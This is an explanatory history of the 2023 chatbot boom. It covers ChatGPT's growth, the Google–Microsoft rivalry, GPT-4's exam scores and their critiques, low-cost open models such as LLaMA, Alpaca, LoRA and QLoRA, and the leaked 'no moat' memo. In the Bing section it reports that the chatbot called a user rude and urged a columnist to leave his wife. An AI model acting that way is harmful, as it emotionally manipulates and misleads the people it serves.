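Newspapers soon called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The UBS analysts had been more careful, writing that in 20 years they could not "recall a faster ramp" in a consumer internet app. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, checked the newspapers' claim against data on other services and found it false. Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in July 2016, reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads are easier to count than active users,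 though, and people had been reading about the game for months before its release. Korzekwa found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch and thought its growth without marketing was remarkable. Instagram took 854 days to reach 100 million users, and Facebook took 1,608.

Meta's Threads, a text-posting service, broke the record in July 2023. It passed 100 million users in under a week, according to a news report carried by techyes. Threads had the advantage that people could join with an existing Instagram account.

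The gap is far wider between ChatGPT and older technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households and the telephone took about six. Later inventions spread faster, and Epoch AI extended that trend to project that a technology introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of households and ten and a half to reach 30%. It estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly less than two years after its launch, and 30% did about six months later.

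This comparison warrants caution. Electricity required wiring streets and homes, while people could use ChatGPT through a web browser on a device they already owned. The older figures count households, and the newer ones count individuals. The starting point is also debatable, since one could date the technology from GPT-3 instead, though Epoch AI says this would add only about two years.

Another difficulty is that weekly use can be very light. Epoch AI estimated that about 7% of Americans used ChatGPT on a given day in March 2025, and that about 5% of its users worldwide were paying in April. Surveys disagree about whether people were using AI more often. Pew found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans reported interacting with language models, whereas Gallup found that the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025. How quickly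 people first tried ChatGPT is well established, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the technology changed what they did.

### The rivals' rush

ChatGPT alarmed Google more than it alarmed any other company. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back because it feared that misuse would damage the company's reputation. Search brought in about 60% of Google's revenue, and a program that answered questions directly might draw people away from the pages that carried its advertisements. Citing The New York Times, Kahn reports that executives declared an internal emergency, that chief executive Sundar Pichai met with teams to redefine the AI strategy, and that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. It intended to release 20 new AI products and demonstrate a search engine with a chat function within the year.

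Microsoft had much less to lose than Google, because its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market and Google had more than 90%. In January Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, and on 7 February it presented a version of Bing with a chatbot built on a new OpenAI model. More than a million people joined the waiting list within two days.

Within a week users were posting strange conversations. When one person asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot told him the year was still 2022 and called him rude when he disagreed. On 14 February Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked with it for two hours. It gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to answer in the tone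 of the questions. One would expect this from a language model, since the most probable continuation of an hour of odd conversation is more of the same. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and began to relax the limits a few days later.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft's event. In a promotional animation, Bard was asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. It answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had done that in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and the shares of Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in value that day. Bing's launch demonstration also contained mistakes. The engineer Dmitri Brereton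 found that its summary of the clothing company Gap's quarterly results included wrong and invented figures. His findings came out a week later and did Microsoft little harm.

Google opened Bard to users in the US and Britain on 21 March, through a waiting list. The chatbot ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, released its chatbot Claude to business customers on 14 March. It had trained the first version in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had used that version for safety research instead of releasing it, and had begun to offer Claude once publicly available models came closer to matching it.

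The rush changed the search market less than Google's alarm might suggest. Microsoft announced in March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, but that number covered the whole search engine, which had been running since 2009. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February and in March offered developers the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003.

### GPT-4's results

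OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. Subscribers could use it in ChatGPT at once, and developers could join a waiting list for the API. Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so the public had already been using a version of it for five weeks. In its technical report, OpenAI gave many test scores but withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it, citing competition and safety.

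On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. GPT-4 beat Flan-U-PaLM's November record by 11 points, using one answer per question instead of a majority vote. Its score was about three points below the test makers' estimate for human experts. OpenAI also machine-translated the questions into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 had in English.

The report's results on exams that people take drew more attention. OpenAI used public questions from these exams and had contractors grade the written answers.

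| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| SAT Math (college admission) | 590 of 800, about 70th percentile | 700 of 800, about 89th percentile |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 147 of 170, about 25th percentile | 163 of 170, about 80th percentile |
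| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature (advanced high school) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 260, below 5th percentile | rating 392, below 5th percentile |

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest where the older model had been weak at reasoning or calculation, and there were none on the essay-based English exams. The difference was also smaller on ordinary requests than you would expect from the exam results. When OpenAI had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from users, they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70%.

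OpenAI also tested the base model on the multiple-choice parts of the exams. It averaged 73.7%, against 74.0% for the version trained with human feedback. The ability to pass exams therefore came from the original next-token training, and the feedback stage added almost nothing. ChatGPT probably felt so new, despite being based on an older model, because feedback training had similarly changed how the model responded more than what it could do.

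Critics questioned whether GPT-4 had seen the exam questions in training. OpenAI had searched its training data for them, rescored each exam without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two results. But the search matched strings of characters, so it would miss a reworded question. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed to a test by the programmer Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. This is strong evidence of memorisation in programming, but not direct evidence about the other exams. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected more broadly that professional exams, such as the bar exam, test subject knowledge much more than they test the work of the profession.

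### The bar exam percentile

The best-known result was the claim that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of would-be lawyers on the Uniform Bar Exam. Half of the exam's score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical tasks. A group led by the law professor Daniel Katz had given the exam to GPT-4 before the model's release. It scored about 298, well above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. The highest pass mark was in the low 270s.

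A year later Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). A percentile depends on who else took the exam. The 90th percentile appeared to come from the February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have failed it before, usually the previous July. Their scores are lower, which flatters anyone measured against them. Martínez estimated GPT-4's position in several other groups:

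| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February sitting, as OpenAI reported | about 90th percentile | – |
| Everyone at a recent July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Compared with the last group, which is the closest to practising lawyers, GPT-4 was average overall and weak in the written part, which resembles legal work more than multiple choice does. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about the essay scores. Katz and colleagues had graded the essays themselves against model answers, without bar examiners' training or official guidelines.

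The correction affects GPT-4's ranking among people much more than its comparison with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's 213 points would have failed the exam everywhere, and its percentile would also fall against a stronger group. The 85-point rise between the models is large by any of these measures, even allowing for some lenient grading. It was fair to say that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but not that it did better than nine in ten lawyers, since even the original percentile compared it with exam candidates.

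### Progress in compressed form

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI spent the time until March testing it, fine-tuning it and reducing harmful answers. People who first heard of language models through ChatGPT therefore saw a model from early 2022 in November and its much stronger successor 104 days later. To them, MMLU scores seemed to have risen by 16 points in less than four months, although the models were about half a year apart.

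Progress looks steadier over a longer period. GPT-4 finished training 27 months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, and it scored 42.5 points higher on MMLU. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, which is still very fast but less than half the rate implied by the release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Developers and researchers had followed the intermediate steps, but most other people had not. Schools were blocking ChatGPT within weeks of its launch, and eight days after GPT-4 came out, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

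## Chatbots built for a few hundred dollars: February to May 2023

On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, an instruction-following model that had cost less than $600 to build. Over the next ten weeks, other teams built at least half a dozen more chatbots by similar methods. Each team needed a good base model of manageable size, a set of requests with good answers, some hours on rented chips and a computer that could run the finished chatbot. Teams had lacked only the base model until Meta presented LLaMA on 24 February.

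### LLaMA: more text than the Chinchilla law advised

Open models of moderate size already existed, but they were weak. The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's model family of 2022, scored 26.1% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, presented four models that did much better:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours (A100 chips) | MMLU score |
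|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion ("7B") | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 | 35.1% |
| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 | 46.9% |
| 32.5 billion ("33B") | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 | 57.8% |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 | 63.4% |

Only the largest model was trained close to the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron and colleagues wanted the best model for a given running cost, so they trained the smaller ones well past that ratio. The smallest model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

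The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an idea of the price of this choice. For 6.7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens the loss is

1.8172 + 0.1843 + 0.0850 = 2.0865,

and training takes 4.0 × 10²² FLOP. The cheapest route to the same loss would be a model of about 15.4 billion parameters trained on 305 billion tokens, for 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. By this estimate Meta spent 43% more training compute than it had to, and got a model that needs 56% less computation for every token it processes. The extra training pays for itself after about 700 billion tokens of use. GPT-3 was producing some 6 billion tokens a day in early 2021, a rate at which that would take just under four months.

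The most noticed result was that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, on most tests. It scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests that both models had scores for, and it scored 46.9% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. It could run on a single GPU, and its training took a quarter as much compute as GPT-3's, by the factor-of-six rule.

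Longer training explains only part of this improvement. The same formula gives a loss of 2.05 for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens and 2.01 for GPT-3, so LLaMA should have done slightly worse on text of equal quality. The rest of the improvement probably came from better text and a better design. Meta's team removed duplicate lines and low-quality pages from its web data and adopted changes to the network from models newer than GPT-3, such as PaLM. All the text was publicly available. About two thirds came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from another filtered web collection, computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site.

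But GPT-3 was almost three years old by then, and LLaMA was still well behind newer models. Even the 65-billion-parameter version scored lower on MMLU than Chinchilla, PaLM and GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0%. Touvron and colleagues suggested that LLaMA trailed Chinchilla and PaLM because its training data included too few books and academic papers.

Meta shared the weights only with researchers, for non-commercial use. About a week later, on 3 March, someone leaked the files, according to a timeline in a leaked internal Google memo that SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The licence still applied, but anyone could now download and alter a model of GPT-3's class.

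### Self-instruct: a model writes its own lessons

LLaMA was a base model, and Meta advised users to phrase prompts so that the answer would be the natural continuation. Instruction tuning could make this unnecessary, but OpenAI had relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, which a university group could hardly afford.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had found a substitute in December. They had GPT-3 write the examples itself:

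1. The researchers and their lab colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a sample answer.
2. A program picked eight instructions at random, six by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and put them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
3. For each new instruction, GPT-3 wrote an input, where the task needed one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it chose the answer first and then wrote a matching input. Otherwise its inputs were one-sided: for a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
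4. A program threw out instructions that were worded too much like existing ones or that involved images, as well as examples that were duplicates or contradicted each other. It added the remaining tasks to the pool, and the cycle began again.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in API fees. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them through OpenAI's own tuning service cost another $338.

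One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Tuning on the examples still raised GPT-3's score on 119 new tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The score measured how closely its answers matched reference answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. An example with a wrong answer in the right format can still teach a model to give a relevant reply and then stop.

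But when Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003, the strongest such model available, rewrite all the answers, a GPT-3 tuned on the new versions did 10% better in human ratings. Adding more instructions helped less, since the gains nearly levelled off after 16,000.

### Alpaca

The Stanford group combined the two advances. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues took the 175 seed tasks from the self-instruct project, used text-davinci-003 from the start and simplified the procedure. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted their prompt on the day of the announcement, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023). The prompt called for 20 varied tasks at once, with inputs and with answers of under 100 words, and included three of the seed tasks as examples. Willison's sample seed tasks include explaining the idiom "black sheep" and writing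 a haiku about summer.

The team collected 52,000 examples this way for less than $500. At OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, $500 bought 25 million tokens, or about 480 per example, including the prompts. The model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just started selling at a tenth of that price, could have produced the same amount of text for $50.

The team then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the examples. This took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

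Five student members of the team compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. The requests came from the self-instruct project's test set and covered e-mails, social media posts and office tasks. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

The near-tie is weaker evidence of equality than it appears. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so Alpaca's true share of wins could have been from 43% to 58%. Each test was also a single, fairly easy request with no follow-up. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which introduced a later chatbot, objected that good chatbots handled this test set so well that people had trouble telling them apart.

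Taori and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary and listed errors in Alpaca's output. One answer gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was until 1974. False statements seemed common, even compared with text-davinci-003's output. The team later took its public demo offline because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

### What the $600 leaves out

Alpaca's budget covered only the last step of a long process. Running eight chips for three hours used 24 GPU-hours. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times as many, to train the base model on the same type of chip. The teacher model, text-davinci-003, was more expensive still. OpenAI has not published its size or training cost, but OPT-175B, a Meta model of GPT-3's size, can serve as a stand-in. Touvron and colleagues estimate that OPT-175B took 809,472 GPU-hours to train. The Stanford team's bill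 implies a price of at most about $4 per GPU-hour, and the table adds a lower rate for comparison.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Cost at $4 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Alpaca | 24 | $48 | $96 |
| Training the LLaMA 7B base model | 82,432 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Training a base model of GPT-3's size | 809,472 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |

Even these figures are too low, because they cover only successful final runs. Meta's team estimated that developing all four LLaMA models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, or about 6 million GPU-hours at the power consumption it assumed. That is more than three times the total for the four final runs. OpenAI also had to pay for the human feedback that made text-davinci-003's outputs useful as training data. The internal documents that Kahn described projected $416 million of spending on computing and data for 2022,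 though that covered much more than one model. The $600 also excludes salaries.

The $600 figure is still correct, but it covers only one step added to other people's work. Once Meta had trained LLaMA, another team could build on it without paying for the training again. The figure is therefore not comparable to the millions that a company spends on training a model from scratch. A fair estimate for a model of Alpaca's quality has to include the cost of the base model, which raises the total to at least about $165,000.

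### LoRA: training a small correction

Alpaca still needed eight of the most expensive chips on the market, mainly for their memory. Ordinary fine-tuning stores each parameter along with its adjustment from the latest examples and two running averages of earlier adjustments. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reported in *QLoRA* that fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA this way takes more than 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, even the 7B model needs about 80 gigabytes, the full capacity of an A100.

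A method from 2021 avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked at Microsoft and wanted to adapt GPT-3 to many tasks without storing a complete copy for each. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a correction ΔW to add to it:

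W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

The correction is the product of two thin matrices. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as many of the matrices in LLaMA 7B do. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same numbers to illustrate the saving:

full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

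LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

Training therefore has to adjust 256 times fewer numbers. The price is that BA cannot represent every possible correction. A small case with a rank of 1 shows why. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) fills a table of nine numbers:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 15 | 18 |

Six numbers are enough to describe it only because every row is a multiple of the first. A rank-8 correction can combine eight such patterns. LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting a trained model takes only a simple change of this kind. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tested on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 numbers wide.

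Because the running averages are needed only for A and B, the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

Rank-8 corrections to two matrices in each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers come to 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model's parameters. Soon after Alpaca appeared, the programmer Eric Wang published alpaca-lora, code that repeated Alpaca's tuning using such corrections. The Google memo quotes a training time of "within hours" on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. People could also share the small correction files without the leaked weights.

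### Quantisation: fitting the model on a laptop

Running a model takes less memory than training it, but the standard format was still too large for many home computers. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each parameter with fewer bits:

7 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 14 gigabytes

7 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.5 gigabytes

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a program has to round the parameters. A simple method takes a small block of parameters, finds the largest absolute value, scales the block so that this value becomes 7, and rounds everything to whole numbers. For the parameters 0.12, −0.40, 0.05 and 0.31, the largest absolute value is 0.40, so the scale is 7 ÷ 0.40 = 17.5, and the program stores 2, −7, 1 and 5. Dividing these by 17.5 gives 0.114, −0.400, 0.057 and 0.286, close to the originals.

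If one parameter in the block were 4.0, the scale would drop to 1.75, and both 0.12 and 0.05 would round to zero. Programs limit this loss of precision by using small blocks, each with its own scale. A 32-bit scale for every 64 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, which brings the 7B model to 3.9 gigabytes. This is close to the size of the actual 4-bit files, which Willison put at about 4 gigabytes, compared with 13.48 for the 16-bit version.

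Smaller files also let a computer generate text faster, because it has to read essentially all the parameters from memory for each new token. The programmer Georgi Gerganov used 4-bit quantisation in llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Willison described it on 13 March, ten days after the leak, and wrote that 4 gigabytes of memory were apparently enough to generate some text. (The Google memo dates this to 18 March.) People had also run the 7B model on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card, though very slowly. Willison warned that he had not seen a reliable comparison between the 4-bit version and the full one. The Stanford students had probably tested Alpaca at full precision, so their result is little evidence of how well the version that fitted on a laptop performed.

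### Vicuna and its contemporaries

Because the recipe was public, the projects that followed differed mainly in where they got their examples. On 30 March, LMSYS, a group of students and professors from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities, announced Vicuna. They trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the sharing website ShareGPT. These conversations were longer and more varied than Alpaca's short exercises, and ChatGPT had written most of the text at OpenAI's expense.

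LMSYS changed the Alpaca training code so that the model learned only from the chatbot's side of each conversation, and raised the maximum length from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The longer texts and a larger dataset raised the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model to about $1,000. The team cut this to $300 by renting spare cloud capacity, which is cheap because the provider can take it back at any moment. Its software saved the work and resumed it elsewhere after an interruption. Training took a day on eight A100 chips, at about $1.60 per GPU-hour. The 7-billion-parameter version cost $140.

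Nomic AI's GPT4All used about 800,000 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, according to the project's code repository, *GPT4All* (2023). Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues released the data, code and weights with their technical report, also titled *GPT4All*, along with a 4-bit version for computers without a graphics card. The Google memo lists GPT4All's training cost as $100. Collecting the answers must have cost extra. At $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, 800,000 exchanges of 300 tokens each would cost $480.

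Berkeley researchers released Koala on 3 April. According to the memo, it cost $100 to train and its data consisted of freely available dialogues. At least some of these came from OpenAI's models, since the notes accompanying Koala's weights refer users to OpenAI's terms as well as Meta's licence. The team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so the files were useless without the original model.

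These projects had the same two legal problems as Alpaca. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use of LLaMA, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to develop competing models. A company could experiment with Vicuna but could not safely sell a product based on it.

The software company Databricks set out to solve both problems. In March it had tuned a two-year-old model with 6 billion parameters, made by the research group EleutherAI, on Alpaca's data. Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023) reports that this took 30 minutes on one machine, and a later company press release put the cost at under $30. When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, the original model produced scraps of biography and an invented online discussion, while the tuned model, Dolly, wrote a letter. Dolly was still a weak model, and when asked for five science-fiction books it named *The Hitchhiker's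 Guide to the Galaxy* twice. Databricks concluded that much of ChatGPT's advantage might come from its instruction data. The company's examples support this for the ability to follow requests, but give little evidence that it holds for the quality of the answers.

Dolly did not depend on LLaMA, but its training data still came from OpenAI. For Dolly 2.0, released on 12 April, Databricks had its own staff write the examples. Willison reports in *Free Dolly* that 5,000 employees helped produce 15,000 pairs of requests and answers, which the company published under a licence that allows commercial use. Dolly 2.0's base model was the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, another EleutherAI model. VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use* pointed out that businesses could now run a chatbot without paying for an API or sending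 their data to another company.

Human data was much more expensive than copied data, though the training bill did not include that expense. If each pair took ten minutes and an employee's time cost $50 an hour, the 15,000 pairs would have cost $125,000, or 250 times what the Stanford team paid for more than three times as many examples. Human data also did not guarantee a good chatbot. In its description of Dolly 2.0, Databricks said the model struggled with complicated prompts, programming, mathematics, facts, dates and humour, and found that it had lost the original model's ability to write well-formatted letters.

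OpenAssistant used contributions from the public instead. Its organisers collected conversations in many languages, had people rate alternative replies, and forbade contributors to use GPT models. The memo dates OpenAssistant's release to 15 April. One version was based on the 33B LLaMA and used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another was based on Pythia, for users who wanted to avoid Meta's licence.

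| Model | Announced in 2023 | Base model | Source of the examples | Reported cost | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 written by text-davinci-003 | under $500 for data, under $100 for training | academic research only |
| GPT4All | late March | LLaMA | about 800,000 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo | $100 for training | open licence for the project's code; Meta's for LLaMA |
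| Vicuna | 30 March | LLaMA 7B and 13B | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT | $140 and $300 for training | non-commercial |
| Koala | 3 April | LLaMA | freely available dialogues, some from OpenAI models | $100 for training | academic research only |
| Dolly 2.0 | 12 April | Pythia 12B | 15,000 pairs by Databricks employees | – | commercial use allowed |
| OpenAssistant | 15 April | LLaMA 33B or Pythia 12B | conversations by members of the public | – | public data; Meta's licence for the LLaMA version |

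### QLoRA and Guanaco

Until May, developers on low budgets had mostly been limited to small models. LoRA reduced the memory needed for the adjustments, but the unchanged matrices still took two bytes per parameter, or 130 gigabytes for the largest LLaMA. Quantisation could shrink them, but existing methods worked only for running a model and failed in training. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined quantisation with LoRA in a method they called QLoRA.

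They stored the base model at four bits and never changed it. Whenever the calculation reached a matrix, the software expanded it to 16 bits, used it and went back to the compact copy. Only the LoRA corrections, which stayed at 16 bits throughout, learned anything. Three further measures made this work for large models:

- The 16 available values were unevenly spaced. A trained model's parameters form a bell curve around zero, so the team placed more of the values near zero, where most parameters lie.
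- The software also quantised the scales, which saved 0.37 bits per parameter, or about 3 gigabytes for the 65-billion-parameter model.
- When an unusually long text filled the graphics card's memory, the software moved the running averages of earlier adjustments to the computer's ordinary memory until it needed them again, and the run did not crash.

Together these cut the memory needed to fine-tune the largest LLaMA model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one professional graphics card.

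The team tested whether rounding parameters this coarsely harmed the models. It tuned all four LLaMA models on two datasets, with the base model stored in different formats. The average MMLU score was 53.0% at 16 bits, 53.1% with the team's own 4-bit format and 52.2% with an ordinary 4-bit format. Training the corrections apparently made up for the rounding errors, provided that the team applied them to every layer. The usual practice of correcting only two kinds of matrices did not match full fine-tuning.

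The same experiments show how little of a chatbot's knowledge comes from tuning. The 7B LLaMA scored 35.1% on MMLU before tuning and 38.8% after training on Alpaca's examples. At 65 billion parameters, tuning lowered the score slightly, from 63.4% to 62.5%. The largest base model scored 28 points higher than the smallest, and Meta had used about 940,000 more GPU-hours to train it.

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train more than 1,000 models, the best of which they named Guanaco. They tuned it on only about 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant, which produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of standard language tasks. Tuning the 65-billion-parameter version took 24 hours on a single GPU, the same total GPU time as Alpaca, though the model was almost ten times as large. The 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24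 gigabytes of memory. By October 2025 QLoRA was a standard technique among LLaMA users, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

The team reported that Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. It warned in the same paper that such tests were not a trustworthy measure of chatbot quality.

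## Whether the cheap chatbots matched ChatGPT: the dispute from May 2023 on

By spring 2023, at least one Google engineer had concluded from the cheap chatbots that the large companies were losing their advantage. On 4 May SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, published an internal Google document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which an anonymous person had shared on a public chat server. A moat, as the investor Warren Buffett uses the term, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named the author as Luke Sernau and reported that the text had appeared inside Google in early April. The leaked version must be slightly later, since its timeline runs to 15 April.

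### The memo's argument

Sernau's argument began with the low cost of fine-tuning. Updating a popular model with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the model, cost about $100 and took less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea could test it and publish the result.

He also argued that these updates accumulate. One person can add instruction tuning, another dialogue, and a third tool use. Each update is mathematically simple, but for a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, 512 updates of rank 8 could in principle add up to any change. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch throws these improvements away. Sernau concluded that many people making quick changes to small models would, in the long run, overcome the advantage of size.

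His last premise was that data quality mattered more than the scaling laws suggested. Many of the open projects trained on small, carefully chosen datasets, often written by other models. Those datasets were public, so Google had no advantage there either.

He concluded from this that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Secrecy would not help, because researchers kept moving between companies and took their knowledge with them. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and to lead the open community, as it had done with Android and Chrome. He saw Meta as the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its model for free.

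Parts of this argument were weak from the start. Sernau wrote that open developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. But the $100 paid only for the last step of training, after Meta had used several hundred thousand dollars' worth of chip time on the base model. The low cost of updates also weakens the point about discarding them, because a $100 update can be made again on a better base model for about $100.

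The memo's evidence for acceleration was partly based on a wrong date. Sernau took a chart of chatbot scores from the Vicuna announcement and added labels putting Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca (Willison, 2023, *Leaked Google document*). His timeline dates Vicuna to 19 March, but LMSYS, the group that built it, announced it on 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca. The gap between LLaMA and Alpaca was also 17 days.

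### The first objections

SemiAnalysis published the memo with a note that it did not agree with the contents, and nor did the other researchers it had asked. Willison called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. Google's management had been moving away from what Sernau advised. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told researchers in February that they could share their work only once it was part of a product.

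In July, Roth's *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, although he had not read it in detail. In the full interview, Patel's *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, he said that Google and DeepMind had produced breakthroughs over the previous decade and that he would bet on them to produce the next ones. He also worried that people with bad intentions could adapt powerful systems they could not have built themselves.

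Neither point answers Sernau directly. Competitors might still be able to copy the results cheaply, however good the record of research behind them, and the danger of misuse is a reason to keep models closed whether or not they stay ahead. People could test the memo's central factual claim, which was that the best small models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

### What Vicuna's "90%" measured

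The best-known evidence came from LMSYS, which announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team used GPT-4 to write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, estimation problems, programming and mathematics. It then showed GPT-4 the answers of two chatbots at a time and had it rate each on a scale of up to 10. Vicuna collected 638 points and ChatGPT 693:

638 ÷ 693 = 0.92

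The average marks were thus 8.0 and 8.7. The chart that Sernau used also gave LLaMA 68%, Alpaca 76% and Bard 93%. Those figures are consistent with a calculation that goes through Vicuna. LLaMA, for instance, scored 513 points in its comparison with Vicuna, which scored 694, and

(513 ÷ 694) × 0.92 = 0.68.

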